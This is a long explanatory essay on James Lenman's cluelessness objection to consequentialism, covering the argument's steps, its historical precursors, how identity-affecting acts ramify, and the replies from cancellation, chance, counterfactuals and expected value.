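# James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" and the original cluelessness objection

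## What did Lenman argue, and against which view?

The philosopher James Lenman published "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in 2000. He argues that the unforeseeable effects of our actions dwarf the foreseeable ones, and that consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which only consequences matter, therefore gives us no way of knowing what we ought to do. Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, calls Lenman the most prominent recent expositor of this concern, though the concern is much older than Lenman's paper.

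### The view under attack

Consequentialism is the view that the moral status of an action depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016), a reply to Lenman, gives the example of a man walking home from work who sees an old lady waiting to cross a busy road. He can stop to help her or keep walking. For a consequentialist, what he ought to do depends on how the world would go in each case. If he has promised to be home by six, the promise matters only because of what would happen if he broke it.

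"Consequences" here means everything that follows from an act, including the old lady's safe arrival on the far pavement and whatever follows from that next week or in a thousand years. Greaves assumes determinism, so for each act there is a fact about which entire future would follow. Lenman simplifies in a similar way. He raises the possibility that futures branch by chance, but sets it aside to "stick to the most tractable cases" (p. 353, as Shiller quotes him), meaning cases with just two possible futures to compare. He thinks chance would only make things harder for the consequentialist.

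Consequentialists disagree about whether an act's rightness depends on its actual consequences or on those the agent has reason to expect. According to objective consequentialism, in the standard form Hájek (2024) presents in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, the right act is the one whose actual consequences, over all time, would be best. According to subjective consequentialism, the right act is the one with the highest expected value, given what the agent believes or has evidence for. An act's expected value is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. These probabilities are usually the agent's credences, or degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

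Suppose the man has a credence of 0.8 that the old lady wants help and 0.2 that she is only waiting for a friend. Suppose also that stopping has a value of +10 if she wants help and −5 if she does not, because he annoys her and gets home late, and that walking on has a value of 0. The expected value of stopping is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, so on the subjective version he ought to stop. If she was in fact waiting for a friend, and nothing else of note followed, then on the objective version stopping was wrong.

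Lenman's argument applies primarily to the objective version of consequentialism, which many consequentialists do not hold. In *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility*, Mason (2015) counts Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill, J. J. C. Smart and Frank Jackson among the defenders of an expected-value view, which she calls "prospectivism". Jackson argues, in a passage Mason quotes, that a guide to action must in some sense be "present to the agent's mind", and the fact that an act would have the best results usually is not.

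Those who keep the objective version usually accept that nobody can apply it, and they distinguish a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is a statement of what makes acts right, whether or not anyone can apply it, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do. The man at the roadside might follow the rule "help people who look as though they need it", or act out of kindness without any rule, and the actual consequences could still be what makes his act right or wrong. Frazier (1994), in *Act Utilitarianism and Decision Procedures*, describes this distinction as the usual reply to the complaint that utilitarian theories are worthless when we actually have to choose. Norcross (1997), in *Consequentialism and commitment*, uses the same distinction to argue that a consequentialist can act directly on natural affection without self-deception.

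The separation does not answer Lenman's objection, because somebody has to choose the decision procedure. On the objective version, a good procedure is presumably one that leads to good actual results. But if the man cannot tell whether stopping tonight will turn out for the best, it is hard to see how he could tell whether a lifetime of stopping would. Alongside the main argument, MIT OpenCourseWare's 2009 teaching handout *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* lists the worry that consequentialism may be unusable even for choosing a decision procedure.

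### The argument in steps

The handout sets out the main argument in nine steps. The version below is shorter, and its step 6 states a general premise where the handout relies on an example.

1. Identity-affecting actions, and actions that lead to them, normally have massive and inscrutable causal ramifications.
2. Many of the most important actions are identity-affecting, and a great many trivial actions lead to actions that are.
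3. So for many important actions, and a great many trivial ones, the foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the actual consequences.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, we can almost never know which acts are right.
6. The correct moral theory would not leave us as ignorant as that.
7. So consequentialism is not the correct moral theory.

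An identity-affecting action is one that changes which people come to exist. Shiller makes the idea workable by tying identity to ancestry and genes, so that nobody could have had different parents or different DNA. Killing a would-be parent is then identity-affecting, and so is introducing two people who later have a child, or delaying a couple so that a different sperm fertilises the egg. Greaves notes that Lenman relies on acts that plainly affect identity, such as killings, abortions and decisions to have children. Helping the old lady does so less obviously. It shifts other people's journeys by a few seconds, and if one of them conceives a child that day, it will very probably be a different child. Causal ramification is the spread of an action's effects through further effects, over generations. The child grows up, delays other people and perhaps has children, and everything that these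 people do is a consequence of the man's decision to stop. Lenman's own example is a bandit who spares a distant ancestor of Hitler.

Few people in this debate contest step 2, and the disagreement is mainly about other parts of the argument. Cowen freely grants the step in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), even though he is defending consequentialism. He supposes that a man who bends down to pick up a banana peel has probably changed which children he will have.

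The argument depends partly on the distant effects being both "massive" and "inscrutable", as step 1 says. If they were massive but predictable, the man could take them into account like any others. If they were unpredictable but small, the benefit to the old lady would still decide the matter, which is roughly what G. E. Moore and Smart hoped. Lenman calls the consequences an agent can foresee "visible" and those no one can foresee "invisible". The trouble comes from invisible consequences large enough to overturn a judgment based on the visible ones. As Greaves puts it more exactly, a verdict based on foreseeable effects holds only if adding in all the other effects would not reverse it.

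How much the visible effects tell us about which act is better depends on the size of the invisible ones. Suppose that stopping is better by 7 on the visible effects, and that the difference in invisible effects follows a bell curve centred on zero. If that curve has a standard deviation of 10, the probability that stopping has the better total consequences is about 0.76, which still gives some guidance. If the standard deviation is 10,000, the probability drops to about 0.5003. Centring the curve on zero is generous to the consequentialist, since Lenman doubts that anyone is entitled to do it. Greaves reaches the same result in general terms, concluding that for any two acts, we are never justified in a credence much above 50 per cent that one of them is objectively better.

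Step 4 matters because it states only the objective version. If expected value replaces actual consequences, step 5 does not follow without further argument, which Lenman offers.

The remaining step, step 6, is the claim that a correct theory would not leave us so ignorant. MIT OpenCourseWare's reconstruction uses a verdict on Hitler instead of this general premise. If consequentialism were true, it would be nearly impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly, and it plainly is not. Other readers report Lenman's conclusion differently. Burch-Brown, in *Clues for consequentialists* (2014), takes Lenman to claim that consequentialism "can provide no basis for ethical guidance". Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), takes him to argue that it "fails as a moral theory". These conclusions differ because a theory could be useless as a guide and still be true.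 A consequentialist who thinks so can regretfully accept everything up to step 5 without accepting step 6, so a good part of the dispute over Lenman's paper is about what a moral theory is for.

### The objection before 2000

William Whewell, the Cambridge philosopher and historian of science, had already raised a version of the objection against Bentham. He argued that "we cannot calculate all the consequences of any action", and so cannot estimate how far an action promotes happiness. His example was a flattering lie, which gives immediate and obvious pleasure. The lie may also damage people's trust in one another, but this damage is so slight and scattered that nobody can show that it outweighs the pleasure, so the utilitarian cannot show that flattery is a vice.

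Mill replied in the 1852 essay "Whewell on Moral Philosophy", reprinted in his *Essays on Ethics, Religion and Society*. He dismissed Whewell's complaint as "an irrelevant truism", arguing that we can foresee some consequences even though we cannot foresee them all. If Whewell were right, there would be no such thing as prudence either, since prudence also depends on calculating consequences. Mill added that moral rules require us to know only the consequences of classes of actions, which he thought much easier. For example, we know that a general liberty to murder would be ruinous, even though we cannot predict every effect of one person's death.

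This is a good answer to anyone who demands complete knowledge of the future, but a weaker one to Lenman. The comparison with prudence is limited because a prudent person is mostly concerned with a single life and can plan without knowing about the year 3000, whereas a consequentialist has to count effects that far ahead. The point about classes of actions is more convincing, and Burch-Brown defends something close to it against Lenman, arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences.

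In the twentieth century some critics linked the objection to the principle that "ought" implies "can", which says that nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do. H. J. McCloskey argued in 1973 that "can" in turn implies "can know", so a theory that makes rightness depend on actual consequences gives us obligations we could not possibly know about. *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (Howard-Snyder 1997) makes the connection better. Suppose Howard-Snyder has to beat Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion, at chess. She can make any of many series of legal moves, at least one of which would beat him. Yet there is a clear sense in which she cannot beat him, because she does not know which moves to make. She argues that producing the best consequences is like that, only harder, so we cannot do it, and if "ought" implies "can", it is false that we always ought to.

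Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that “Ought” Implies “Can”?*, agrees with Howard-Snyder that ignorance can make a person unable to do something. His example is a person who does not know the combination of a safe. She can dial any ten digits, including the right ten, but she cannot, in the ordinary sense, open it. But he thinks Howard-Snyder's argument fails, because objective consequentialism ranks only the acts available to the agent and so is automatically compatible with "ought implies can". This dispute does not affect Lenman's argument, because its seven steps depend only on what we are able to know, not on what we are able to do. Howard-Snyder's target was also narrower than Lenman's, and Mason lists her among those who favour the expected-value view.

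In 1998 Shelly Kagan described the objection, in a textbook passage that Cowen quotes, as perhaps the most common one to consequentialism. As Kagan summarised it, without endorsing it, "you will never be absolutely certain" what all the consequences of an act will be. Even if all the evidence suggests that an act is right, it may have horrible results and so turn out to have been wrong.

### Uncertainty and cluelessness

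Kagan's phrase about absolute certainty shows where Lenman's argument departs from the familiar one. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, treats the two as distinct objections, and so does Greaves. Greaves says it is neither problematic nor surprising that we are never certain which of two acts will have the better consequences, since we are certain of very little. She considers it a different matter if we can never have "even the faintest idea" which act that is.

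The man at the roadside is uncertain whether the old lady wants help, but he has evidence: she is looking at the traffic, she has stepped forward twice, and nobody is coming to meet her. His credence of 0.8 is based on that evidence, and he could improve it by looking for longer. He is also clueless about whether stopping will lead, by changing who is conceived, to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. Nothing he can see is evidence either way, and looking for longer would not help. Lenman objects that the man has almost no evidence about most of what will follow from the act, whereas the older objection was that his evidence falls short of proof. To convey the scale of this ignorance, Cowen asks whether we can have the right moral theory if we cannot know 90 per cent, or perhaps 99.9 per cent, of what counts toward a good outcome.

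As Greaves points out, Lenman is not very explicit about what cluelessness means. It might mean that the man should think a dictator equally likely to result whichever way he chooses, or that he should have no definite credence on the question at all. The difference matters because an expected-value calculation is possible in the first case but problematic in the second.

The stronger complaint was not entirely new either. Whewell had written that we cannot calculate the results of the flattering lie "with any certainty, or even probability", which goes well beyond a demand for proof. Norcross (1990), in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, came even closer to the complaint. He conceded that we often have very little reason to believe that one choice will have better total consequences than another, and that the unforeseen bad effects of a choice may massively outweigh the good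 ones we foresee. He thought consequentialists could accept this by relying on expected value.

Lenman argued that a choice might go on making a difference far beyond what anyone can foresee, which Norcross had only granted for the sake of discussion. Whewell had also described untraceable effects, but his were faint, a slight wearing away of trust. Lenman proposed a mechanism, the replacement of some future people by others, that would make such effects large and the normal result of important actions rather than occasional bad luck. He also went further than Howard-Snyder by rejecting the retreat to expected value as well as objective consequentialism.

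## Do ordinary actions have vast effects that nobody can foresee?

Lenman's argument starts with the empirical claim that identity-affecting actions normally have massive and inscrutable effects. He supports it with a story about a bandit.

### The bandit and Hitler's ancestor

The story is set in what is now southern Germany, a hundred years before the birth of Jesus (pp. 344–5, as Shiller quotes it). A bandit named Richard raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so the people Hitler killed are also "victims of Richard's sparing of Angie". Richard had no way to foresee this at the time.

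Almost anyone Richard might have spared could probably take Angie's place in the story. The number of places in a family tree doubles with each generation back, so over the hundred or so generations between Hitler and Angie it reaches about 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. Far fewer people were alive in Angie's day, so the same people must fill many places each. Shiller concludes that Hitler is descended from most people of that era who have any twentieth-century descendants.

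By the same arithmetic, Angie was probably an ancestor of many of Hitler's victims. Killing her would not have saved them, because they would never have existed. A different population would have taken their place, with a history nobody can describe. So even with hindsight we cannot tell whether sparing her had better results than killing her would have had, and Lenman says only that "perhaps" Richard should not have spared her.

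The effects also multiply over time. If Angie's child has two children who survive, and every descendant does the same, each generation is twice as large as the last. After twenty generations, or about five hundred years, there are more than a million descendants, provided that they never have children with each other. In reality they do, which slows the growth, but by then the changes have reached much of the population. The new people also affect unrelated families by introducing couples, delaying them or killing one partner.

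### How a trivial act reaches as far

Few of us ever decide whether a villager lives, but ordinary actions can also change who is born. The few seconds' delay the man causes by helping the old lady can change which child a couple conceives. Shiller estimates that any two parents can produce about 70 trillion combinations of chromosomes, and the combination they get depends on which sperm reaches the egg. If the delay leads to a different child, the man is causally responsible for the difference between everything that child does and everything the other child would have done. Greaves expects the number of people whose identity the man affects to rise with each generation.

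A world with different people is not necessarily better or worse. Shiller points out that Lenman needs a further premise, since a new population might behave much like the one it replaced. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout similarly questions whether the Holocaust depended on Hitler's birth. Anyone who thinks that economic and political forces shape history more than individuals do will take this doubt seriously. It counts against the idea that buying a different cereal redirects world history, but Lenman's argument about everyday choices doesn't require that. It requires only that the invisible effects outweigh the benefit of helping one old lady once, and the lives of two different children will nearly always differ by more than that.

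Another way to shrink the effects is to deny that they are really effects of the man's action. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, uses David Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causation. Flipping a light switch turns on a lamp in almost any circumstances, so the causal link is insensitive. But suppose helping the old lady changes the traffic, and two people meet as a result and have a son, Max. That link is sensitive because it holds only if countless other things also happen as they did, and any of them could equally well count as "the" cause of Max. Lenman himself relies on causal systems that are "extremely sensitive to very small and localized variations" (p. 347).

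This may matter for blame, but it does not make the effects smaller. A consequentialist compares whole futures, and the future with Max differs from the one without him whether or not anyone would say the man caused the difference. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout considers a similar reply, that other people's voluntary acts break the chain of consequences, and warns that it may stray too far from the spirit of consequentialism. Our reasons to relieve a famine do not seem to depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused it.

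### Ripples on a pond

Moore (1903), in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, saw that consequentialists need some reason to ignore the far future. He suggested that as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever act we choose, and the effects of the act itself survive only as "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". Great goods and evils are mostly concentrated and prominent, so these remaining effects should make little difference to them, and usually "it will be all the same a hundred years hence". J. J. C. Smart later compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples from a stone dropped into a pond.

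Conception undermines both parts of Moore's suggestion. The other circumstances do not stay the same, because they involve different people. The effects do not stay thinly spread either, since the existence of one person rather than another is a prominent difference that recurs in every later generation. Moore was right that each event depends on a great many acts, but an event can still be highly sensitive to each of them, as a conception is. Shiller suggests that Moore, writing when people knew little about genetics, may not have seen this.

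Moore admitted that he had no proof, and that without one we have no rational ground for calling one act even probably right and another wrong. In the passage Norcross quotes, Smart defends the ripples postulate by arguing that we could not know what to do unless we could ignore remote consequences. That explains why a utilitarian would like the postulate to be true, but it is not evidence for it, and Norcross saw no good reason to believe it.

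Effects die out in some imaginable cases, though few real choices are like them. If an asteroid will kill everyone within the hour whatever anybody does, a kind word now has no distant effects. Slater (2026), in *The Journal of Ethics*, uses "closed scenarios" for cases described so that massive ramification is impossible, and argues that consequentialists can still make moral evaluations in them.

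### Do the effects cancel out?

Greaves uses a random walk to answer the suggestion that, if the effects do not fade, the good and bad ones may roughly balance. A random walk is a sum of independent steps, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Some steps will almost certainly cancel out, but the typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps the average distance is about 80, and the chance of being exactly at zero is about 0.8 per cent. After a million steps the average distance is about 800.

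Suppose that each step stands for one invisible effect, and that helping the old lady is also worth 1. After 10,000 steps, the invisible effects are smaller than the visible benefit only if they cancel exactly. In about 49.6 per cent of cases, they add up to a negative number and reverse the verdict. People probably expect the effects to cancel because they are thinking about proportions. A distance of 80 is 0.8 per cent of 10,000 steps, while 800 is only 0.08 per cent of a million. The imbalance shrinks relative to the number of steps, but a consequentialist has to count its total size, which grows.

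Elgin, in *The Unreliability of Foreseeable Consequences* (2015), reaches a similar result for two acts, A and B, where A's foreseeable effects are better by 10 units. With 1,000 unforeseen consequences, B still has a more than 40 per cent chance of turning out better than A, and that chance approaches 50 per cent as the number of unforeseen consequences rises. Elgin concludes that acting on foreseeable consequences is barely more reliable than acting at random.

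Both calculations depend on how large the visible difference is, because the typical size of the invisible effects grows only with the square root of the number of people changed. Suppose that an act changes the identity of ten billion future people, and that each change independently makes the world better or worse by the value of one life. The invisible effects then come to about 80,000 lives on average, for better or worse. That is far more than the value of helping the old lady, but tiny compared with a visible difference of several million lives, as in the Holocaust. To match six million lives on average, the act would have to change more than 50 trillion people. So cancellation may be good enough for very momentous acts, as Cowen thought, if the future is not too long and no single invisible effect is very large. The second condition is the doubtful one, because one of the changed people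 could be another Hitler, and that one change would be worth millions of lives. For momentous acts, unlike everyday ones, Lenman's argument therefore requires either that individuals can change history or that the future is extremely long.

The effects could also cancel out if they were not independent and something pulled their total back towards zero whenever it drifted away. Nobody in this debate has shown that anything does this in a deterministic world, though something similar may happen if the world is chancy.

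### Chance and the spread of futures

Lenman set branching futures aside because he thought they made things worse for the consequentialist. Shiller argues that they could make the distant effects of most acts negligible. If chance events are common, an act leaves open an enormous number of futures, each with its own probability, and these futures and their probabilities may be almost the same for two different acts.

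Shiller measures the difference between two acts with a "probability shift", which is half the sum of the differences between each possible outcome's probabilities under the two acts. Tossing a coin so that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, rather than 50, is a shift of 0.1. An act has massive effects in this sense if it produces a noticeable shift in something we care about. Buying one brand of cereal would qualify if it shifted the probability of a genocide in the next century by 0.02.

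Shiller suggests that the generations between Richard and Hitler may work like a shuffle. If somebody puts the three of diamonds on top of a deck and then shuffles fairly, that card is no more likely than any other to end up on top. By sparing Angie, Richard made it possible for Hitler himself to be born, since Hitler had to descend from her. But Richard may not have changed the probability that somebody just like Hitler would come to power in the twentieth century.

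The general argument relies on the fact that two large random samples from the same population tend to resemble each other. Shiller treats the futures that an act leaves open as if they were a random sample of all the futures open before it. The samples must also be large relative to the number of importantly different outcomes. Shiller illustrates this by rating every second of a quintillion lives on a scale from −2,000 to 2,000, which gives about 10³¹ possible totals. A deck of cards has about 10⁶⁷ possible orders. If each order led to a different future, a single shuffle could lead to an average of roughly 10³⁶ futures for each total.

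Shiller's example with two coins shows how the effect of an early difference can fade. One coin lands heads 98 per cent of the time and the other lands tails 98 per cent of the time. You start with one of them. After each toss, you keep the same coin if it landed the way it is biased and switch to the other if it did not. The probability that the 100th toss matches the first coin's bias is ½ + ½ × 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 50.8 per cent, which is only about 0.008 above an even chance. Starting with the other coin instead changes the probability of heads on that toss by twice as much, about 0.017. The preprint of Shiller's paper says this change is less than 0.01, which is true only of the difference from an even chance. The mistake does not affect the argument, since after 200 tosses the change is only about 0.0003.

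The bias wears off because any toss can reverse it. If every later toss had to repeat the result of the first, the choice of first coin would have a permanent effect. Shiller accepts that some acts have such effects but thinks that routine ones do not.

The assumption that the futures are like a random sample is more open to question. A larger sample reduces the effects of luck, but not of bias. If stopping for the old lady tilted all later history very slightly towards war, no number of branches would remove the tilt. Shiller answers that such a tilt would have to persist through wildly different histories, including some in which Manichaeanism replaces Christianity and others in which the industrial revolution starts early in the East. Angie's possible descendants would also have much the same range of genes as anyone else's. For an act like helping the old lady, this seems right. But the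 argument requires chances that are part of the fundamental laws of nature and don't just reflect our ignorance. It therefore doesn't apply if determinism is true, and Shiller leaves open whether determinism is true.

Even if Shiller is right, similar chances do not help someone who cares about the actual outcome. Suppose two drums hold identical sets of lottery tickets, with prizes spread evenly from minus one million to plus one million, and drawing from the left drum earns a bonus of 7. The left drum is the better bet, because its average is higher by 7. But the probability that a ticket from the left drum, with the bonus, will beat one from the right exceeds one half by less than 0.00001. So a consequentialist who ranks acts by their chance-weighted averages can use Shiller's result, but one who holds that the right act is the one that actually turns out best is as clueless as before.

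### Is there a fact about the other future?

If the man draws from the left drum, there may be no truth about which ticket he would have drawn from the right one, and Hájek argues that there is none. In his version of the example, you help the old lady when you could have gone to the pub. He treats it as a joke to say that if you had gone to the pub, the next coin toss would have landed heads. Saying "tails" would be no better, because the coin might have landed either way. Conceptions are lotteries too, so there is no truth about which children would have followed your visit to the pub, or how good their lives would have been. Objective consequentialism requires such statements to be true, but Hájek thinks they are false, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker treats them as indeterminate.

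Determinism does not obviously help. "If you had gone to the pub" does not specify whether you would have arrived 17 or 18 milliseconds after a given second, and a difference that small might change who is conceived. You also could not choose between the two arrival times. Hájek calls this problem "clumsiness" and considers it worse than cluelessness, because you could not act on the information even if God gave it to you. He also rejects Greaves's assumption that under determinism a precisely described act fixes the whole future. He objects that one person's movements are only a tiny part of the state of the world, and that the laws determine what happens next only given the whole state.

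Hájek argues that, under determinism, we can't suppose that you went to the pub and keep everything else as it actually was. You could have gone only if a law of nature had been broken or the past had been different all the way back to the Big Bang. Either change could happen in many ways, which might lead to different futures.

This argument depends on the sensitivity Lenman describes. If effects faded, every way of going to the pub would lead to a future of about the same value, and a consequentialist could compare that value with the value of helping. Lenman had noticed the problem himself, remarking that talk of such complex alternative histories might be "metaphysical nonsense on stilts", with nothing there "for even God to know" (p. 352, as Hájek quotes him), but he did not develop the point.

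Some philosophers believe that for any supposition there is an exact fact about what the world would have been like if it had been true. If they are right, the man's problem is again only ignorance. Hájek objects that a coin's landing makes a prediction about it true or false, but nothing that ever happens settles a claim about how an untossed coin would have landed. Believers in such facts therefore have to accept infinitely many of them with nothing further to explain them, which is a lot for a moral theory to assume.

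One repair Hájek finds promising is to define the right act as the one with the highest expected value, using objective chances at the time of the choice. There can be a chance of some result given that you go to the pub, even if you never go. Shiller's argument would then count directly in favour of helping the old lady. But an act could be right even though an alternative would have turned out better, which the standard objective version rules out.

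## Can consequentialists act on expected value instead?

Consequentialists can answer Lenman by giving up the objective version of their view and ranking acts by expected value. The man at the roadside has no reason to think that stopping for the old lady is more likely to lead to a future dictator than walking on. So he can ignore that possibility, along with everything else he cannot foresee, and compare the two acts by the visible benefit to the old lady. Lenman made four objections to this reply (pp. 353–9).

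### How the distant effects drop out

Greaves puts the reply in terms of two acts and two possible distant outcomes, E1 and E2. Let p be the man's credence that stopping would lead to E1 and walking on to E2. Let q be his credence in the reverse, that stopping would lead to E2 and walking on to E1. If V(E1) and V(E2) are the values of the two outcomes, the distant effects change the expected advantage of stopping by

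p(V(E1) − V(E2)) + q(V(E2) − V(E1)) = (p − q)(V(E1) − V(E2)).

When p = q this is zero, however far apart the two values are. Greaves argues that p and q should be equal, because for any story in which stopping leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking on does. If the same is true of every unforeseeable effect, an act's expected value depends only on its foreseeable effects.

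The credences p and q must be almost equal for the benefit to the old lady to decide the matter. Suppose that E1 is better than E2 by 1,000,000 units and that helping her is worth 1. If q exceeds p by just 0.00001, the distant effects count against stopping by 10 units, which outweighs the benefit to her. With these values, p and q must differ by less than one in a million. Nobody knows his own credences that precisely, so the man cannot estimate p and q separately and find that they match. He needs a general reason for thinking them equal, and the symmetry between the two stories is meant to supply it.

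The reply also requires a broad notion of what is foreseeable. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if we have clear overall reason to think it more likely on one act than on the other, even if it is very unlikely on both. For example, a driver who runs a red light on an empty road has to count the small added risk of killing somebody.

Fred Feldman argued in 2006 that utilitarians who worry that their theory is impractical should not turn to expected utility. As Greaves reads him, he thinks we know even less about expected values than about actual ones, since we would have to estimate each act's expected value over the whole future. She answers that to compare two acts, we need only the difference between their expected values. Similarly, a shopper with two baskets that are identical except for one extra apple knows which costs more without adding up either bill.

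### Does ignorance justify equal credences?

Lenman first objects that setting p equal to q presupposes a principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities the evidence does not distinguish should get equal credence. Greaves agrees that it does. Without some such rule, she could not criticise someone who admits to having no reason for being 90 per cent confident that stopping, rather than walking on, would produce the dictator.

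The rule seems right for a coin you know nothing about, but it gives contradictory results when the possibilities can be divided up in more than one way. In the slides for a talk on the subject, Greaves imagines drawing a book from her shelf and asks how confident you should be that its cover is red. It is either red or not, which suggests ½. But it is also red, green, blue, yellow or something else, which suggests 1/5.

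The problem is harder to avoid with continuous quantities. With the colours, you might reply that neither list is natural, so the principle does not apply. But suppose all you know about a cube is that its sides are between 0 and 2 centimetres long. The probability that they are shorter than 1 centimetre seems to be ½. Yet the cube's volume is between 0 and 8 cubic centimetres, and the probability that it is less than 1 seems to be 1/8. These are the same possibility, and length is no more natural a measure than volume. Puzzles of this kind have persuaded many philosophers to abandon the principle altogether, so Lenman is not alone in rejecting it.

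Greaves thinks they go too far, since the contradictions refute only the unrestricted principle. Medical statisticians routinely start from a "flat" prior, which spreads credence evenly over the possibilities before any data come in. Someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about which treatments are likely to help. Mason claims even more in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, that all practical reasoning depends on the principle. Greaves concedes that nobody yet knows how to state the correct restricted version, but she finds it intuitively clear that it covers the roadside case.

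One reason to agree with her about the roadside is that the man's possibilities come in pairs, and a finer description splits both members of a pair alike. If he distinguishes dictators who seize power in a coup from those who win an election, he has two stories in which stopping leads to a dictator and two in which walking on does. The book is different because "not red" splits into several colours while "red" does not. So the partition problem does not arise for the man, provided that the two stories in each pair are equally plausible.

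A bolder reply does not rely on the principle. On this view, the man has a reason to help and nobody has given him a reason not to. The possibility that the child she delays might be a dictator doesn't count as one until somebody shows that the risk is greater if he helps. This is attractive as a claim about the burden of proof, but less good as a defence of expected value. The expected value of stopping includes a term for the distant effects. Declining to give that term a number is different from setting it at zero, and it leaves the total without a number too.

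### The dog on the beach

Even if the principle of indifference is sound, Lenman thinks it leaves consequentialists with reasons that are far too weak. In his example, the Allied commanders planning D-Day must choose between two French beaches. One is probably much better than the other, and the future of civilisation may depend on the choice, but they have no idea which is better. They do know that if they land at beach A, a dog will break its leg. If they apply the principle of indifference to the military question, the dog's injury determines where they land. Lenman considers the injury an extremely weak reason for choosing beach B, a "drop in the ocean" (p. 356), and thinks that a consequentialist's visible reasons are generally just as weak.

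The obvious answer is that a foreseeable harm matters just as much however large the unforeseeable consequences are. A broken leg hurts the dog no less because a war is at stake, and MIT OpenCourseWare's handout says that a human life is no less valuable because other lives are also at stake. The commanders also seem to have no better method. If they ignore the dog and toss a coin, they will break its leg half the time and be no more likely to win the war.

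Cowen suspects that Lenman's intuition draws on the Principle of Roughness, Cowen's name for the idea that two complex options can be roughly equal in value and remain so after a small improvement to one of them. If we cannot rank Beethoven above Mozart, discovering a pleasant two-minute piano piece by Beethoven need not change that, though discovering fifty new symphonies as good as his Fifth probably would. Cowen concludes that uncertainty about the distant future may make small benefits matter less, but that large benefits still matter. We should stop a terrorist from detonating a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, even though stopping him will change who is born and may lead to another Hitler.

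He gives two further reasons for stopping the bomber. The first is that the explosion would probably also make the long run worse, by encouraging more attacks and perhaps contributing to a wider collapse. The second is that an asteroid might hit the earth and cut the future short, and he argues that this possibility should decide the matter if everything else is incalculable. The second argument will not persuade Lenman, because it assumes that the incalculable part can count for nothing, which Lenman disputes.

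Burch-Brown worries in *Clues for consequentialists* that larger actions will tend to have larger hidden consequences too, in which case the bomb is no easier to judge than the dog. The worry seems overstated when the hidden consequences are changes in who exists. After enough centuries, even a few seconds' delay at a crossing may have replaced the whole population with different people, so a bomb's effect on who exists could be no larger.

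Roughness does not fit the beach example very well. Cowen changes the example so that landing at one beach will kill a hundred innocent civilians, and says that the commanders should obviously choose the other. Suppose that a million lives depend on finding the right beach. A hundred is one ten-thousandth of that, so if the stakes were large enough to make the comparison rough, a hundred lives should make almost as little difference to the choice as the dog does, but they make a clear difference. This suggests that people hesitate over the dog because they are unsure how much a dog's leg matters compared with human lives, as Cowen also suggests, and that the size of the unknown stakes has little to do with it.

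Cowen's next variation is less comforting for consequentialists than he intends. The commanders' only militarily relevant information is now that beach A is better if there is a windstorm, which is very unlikely. Cowen says they should choose beach A, and that in real life we nearly always have some such slight information. But suppose the chance of a storm is one in a thousand, and that in a storm beach A would save a million more lives. Beach A is then better by 1,000 lives in expectation, and the commanders should land there even if it means killing the hundred civilians. A faint clue about the large stakes can therefore outweigh a substantial visible benefit, which is decisive only when there are no such clues.

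Another of Lenman's objections applies only to consequentialists who think an act's unforeseeable consequences weaken the reasons given by its foreseeable ones. Some acts may have no vast ramifications, and the reasons for these would keep their full strength. Absurdly, a castaway with one day to live would then have a stronger reason to choose a ripe mango over a sour one than a doctor has to save a child, because the child may have descendants. On the expected-value view, the strength of the doctor's reason matches the size of the benefit to the child.

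### Ignorance and indifference

Lenman also calls it a "sophistry" to treat an expected value of zero that comes from total ignorance like one that comes from knowing that nothing is at stake. Suppose one sealed box is empty, while opening another will either cause a future genocide or prevent one, and you have no idea which. If those two possibilities are equally likely and equally weighty, opening either box has an expected value of zero, but almost everyone would feel differently about opening the second.

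The difference between the boxes does show up in the calculation if you can find out more. Suppose the genocide counts for plus or minus 1,000,000 units, and leaving the box closed counts for zero. If you could learn what the second box does before you choose, you would open it only in the good case, which gives an expected value of 500,000. So it would be worth giving up almost that much for the information, whereas information about the empty box is worth nothing.

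If there is nothing more to learn, the two cases can differ only in the attitude they call for. A consequentialist can agree that you should dread the second box and wish you knew more. To damage the expected-value view, Lenman needs the cases to call for different choices, and it is hard to say what the different choice would be. Leaving the second box closed is no safer, since opening it may prevent the genocide. Cowen makes a similar point about a cure for children with smallpox. If the distant future becomes harder to predict, it does so whether or not we cure them, and the children's lives still count in favour of the cure.

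### Why prefer the higher expected value?

Suppose that helping the old lady is better by 1 unit on the visible effects, and that the difference in distant effects follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000. The probability that helping is better overall is then 50.04 per cent, and whether it turns out better or worse, the average difference is about 800 units. Lenman is right that the man has almost no reason to believe that helping will have the better results, but his critics are right that its expected advantage is exactly 1, and would be even if the standard deviation were a million.

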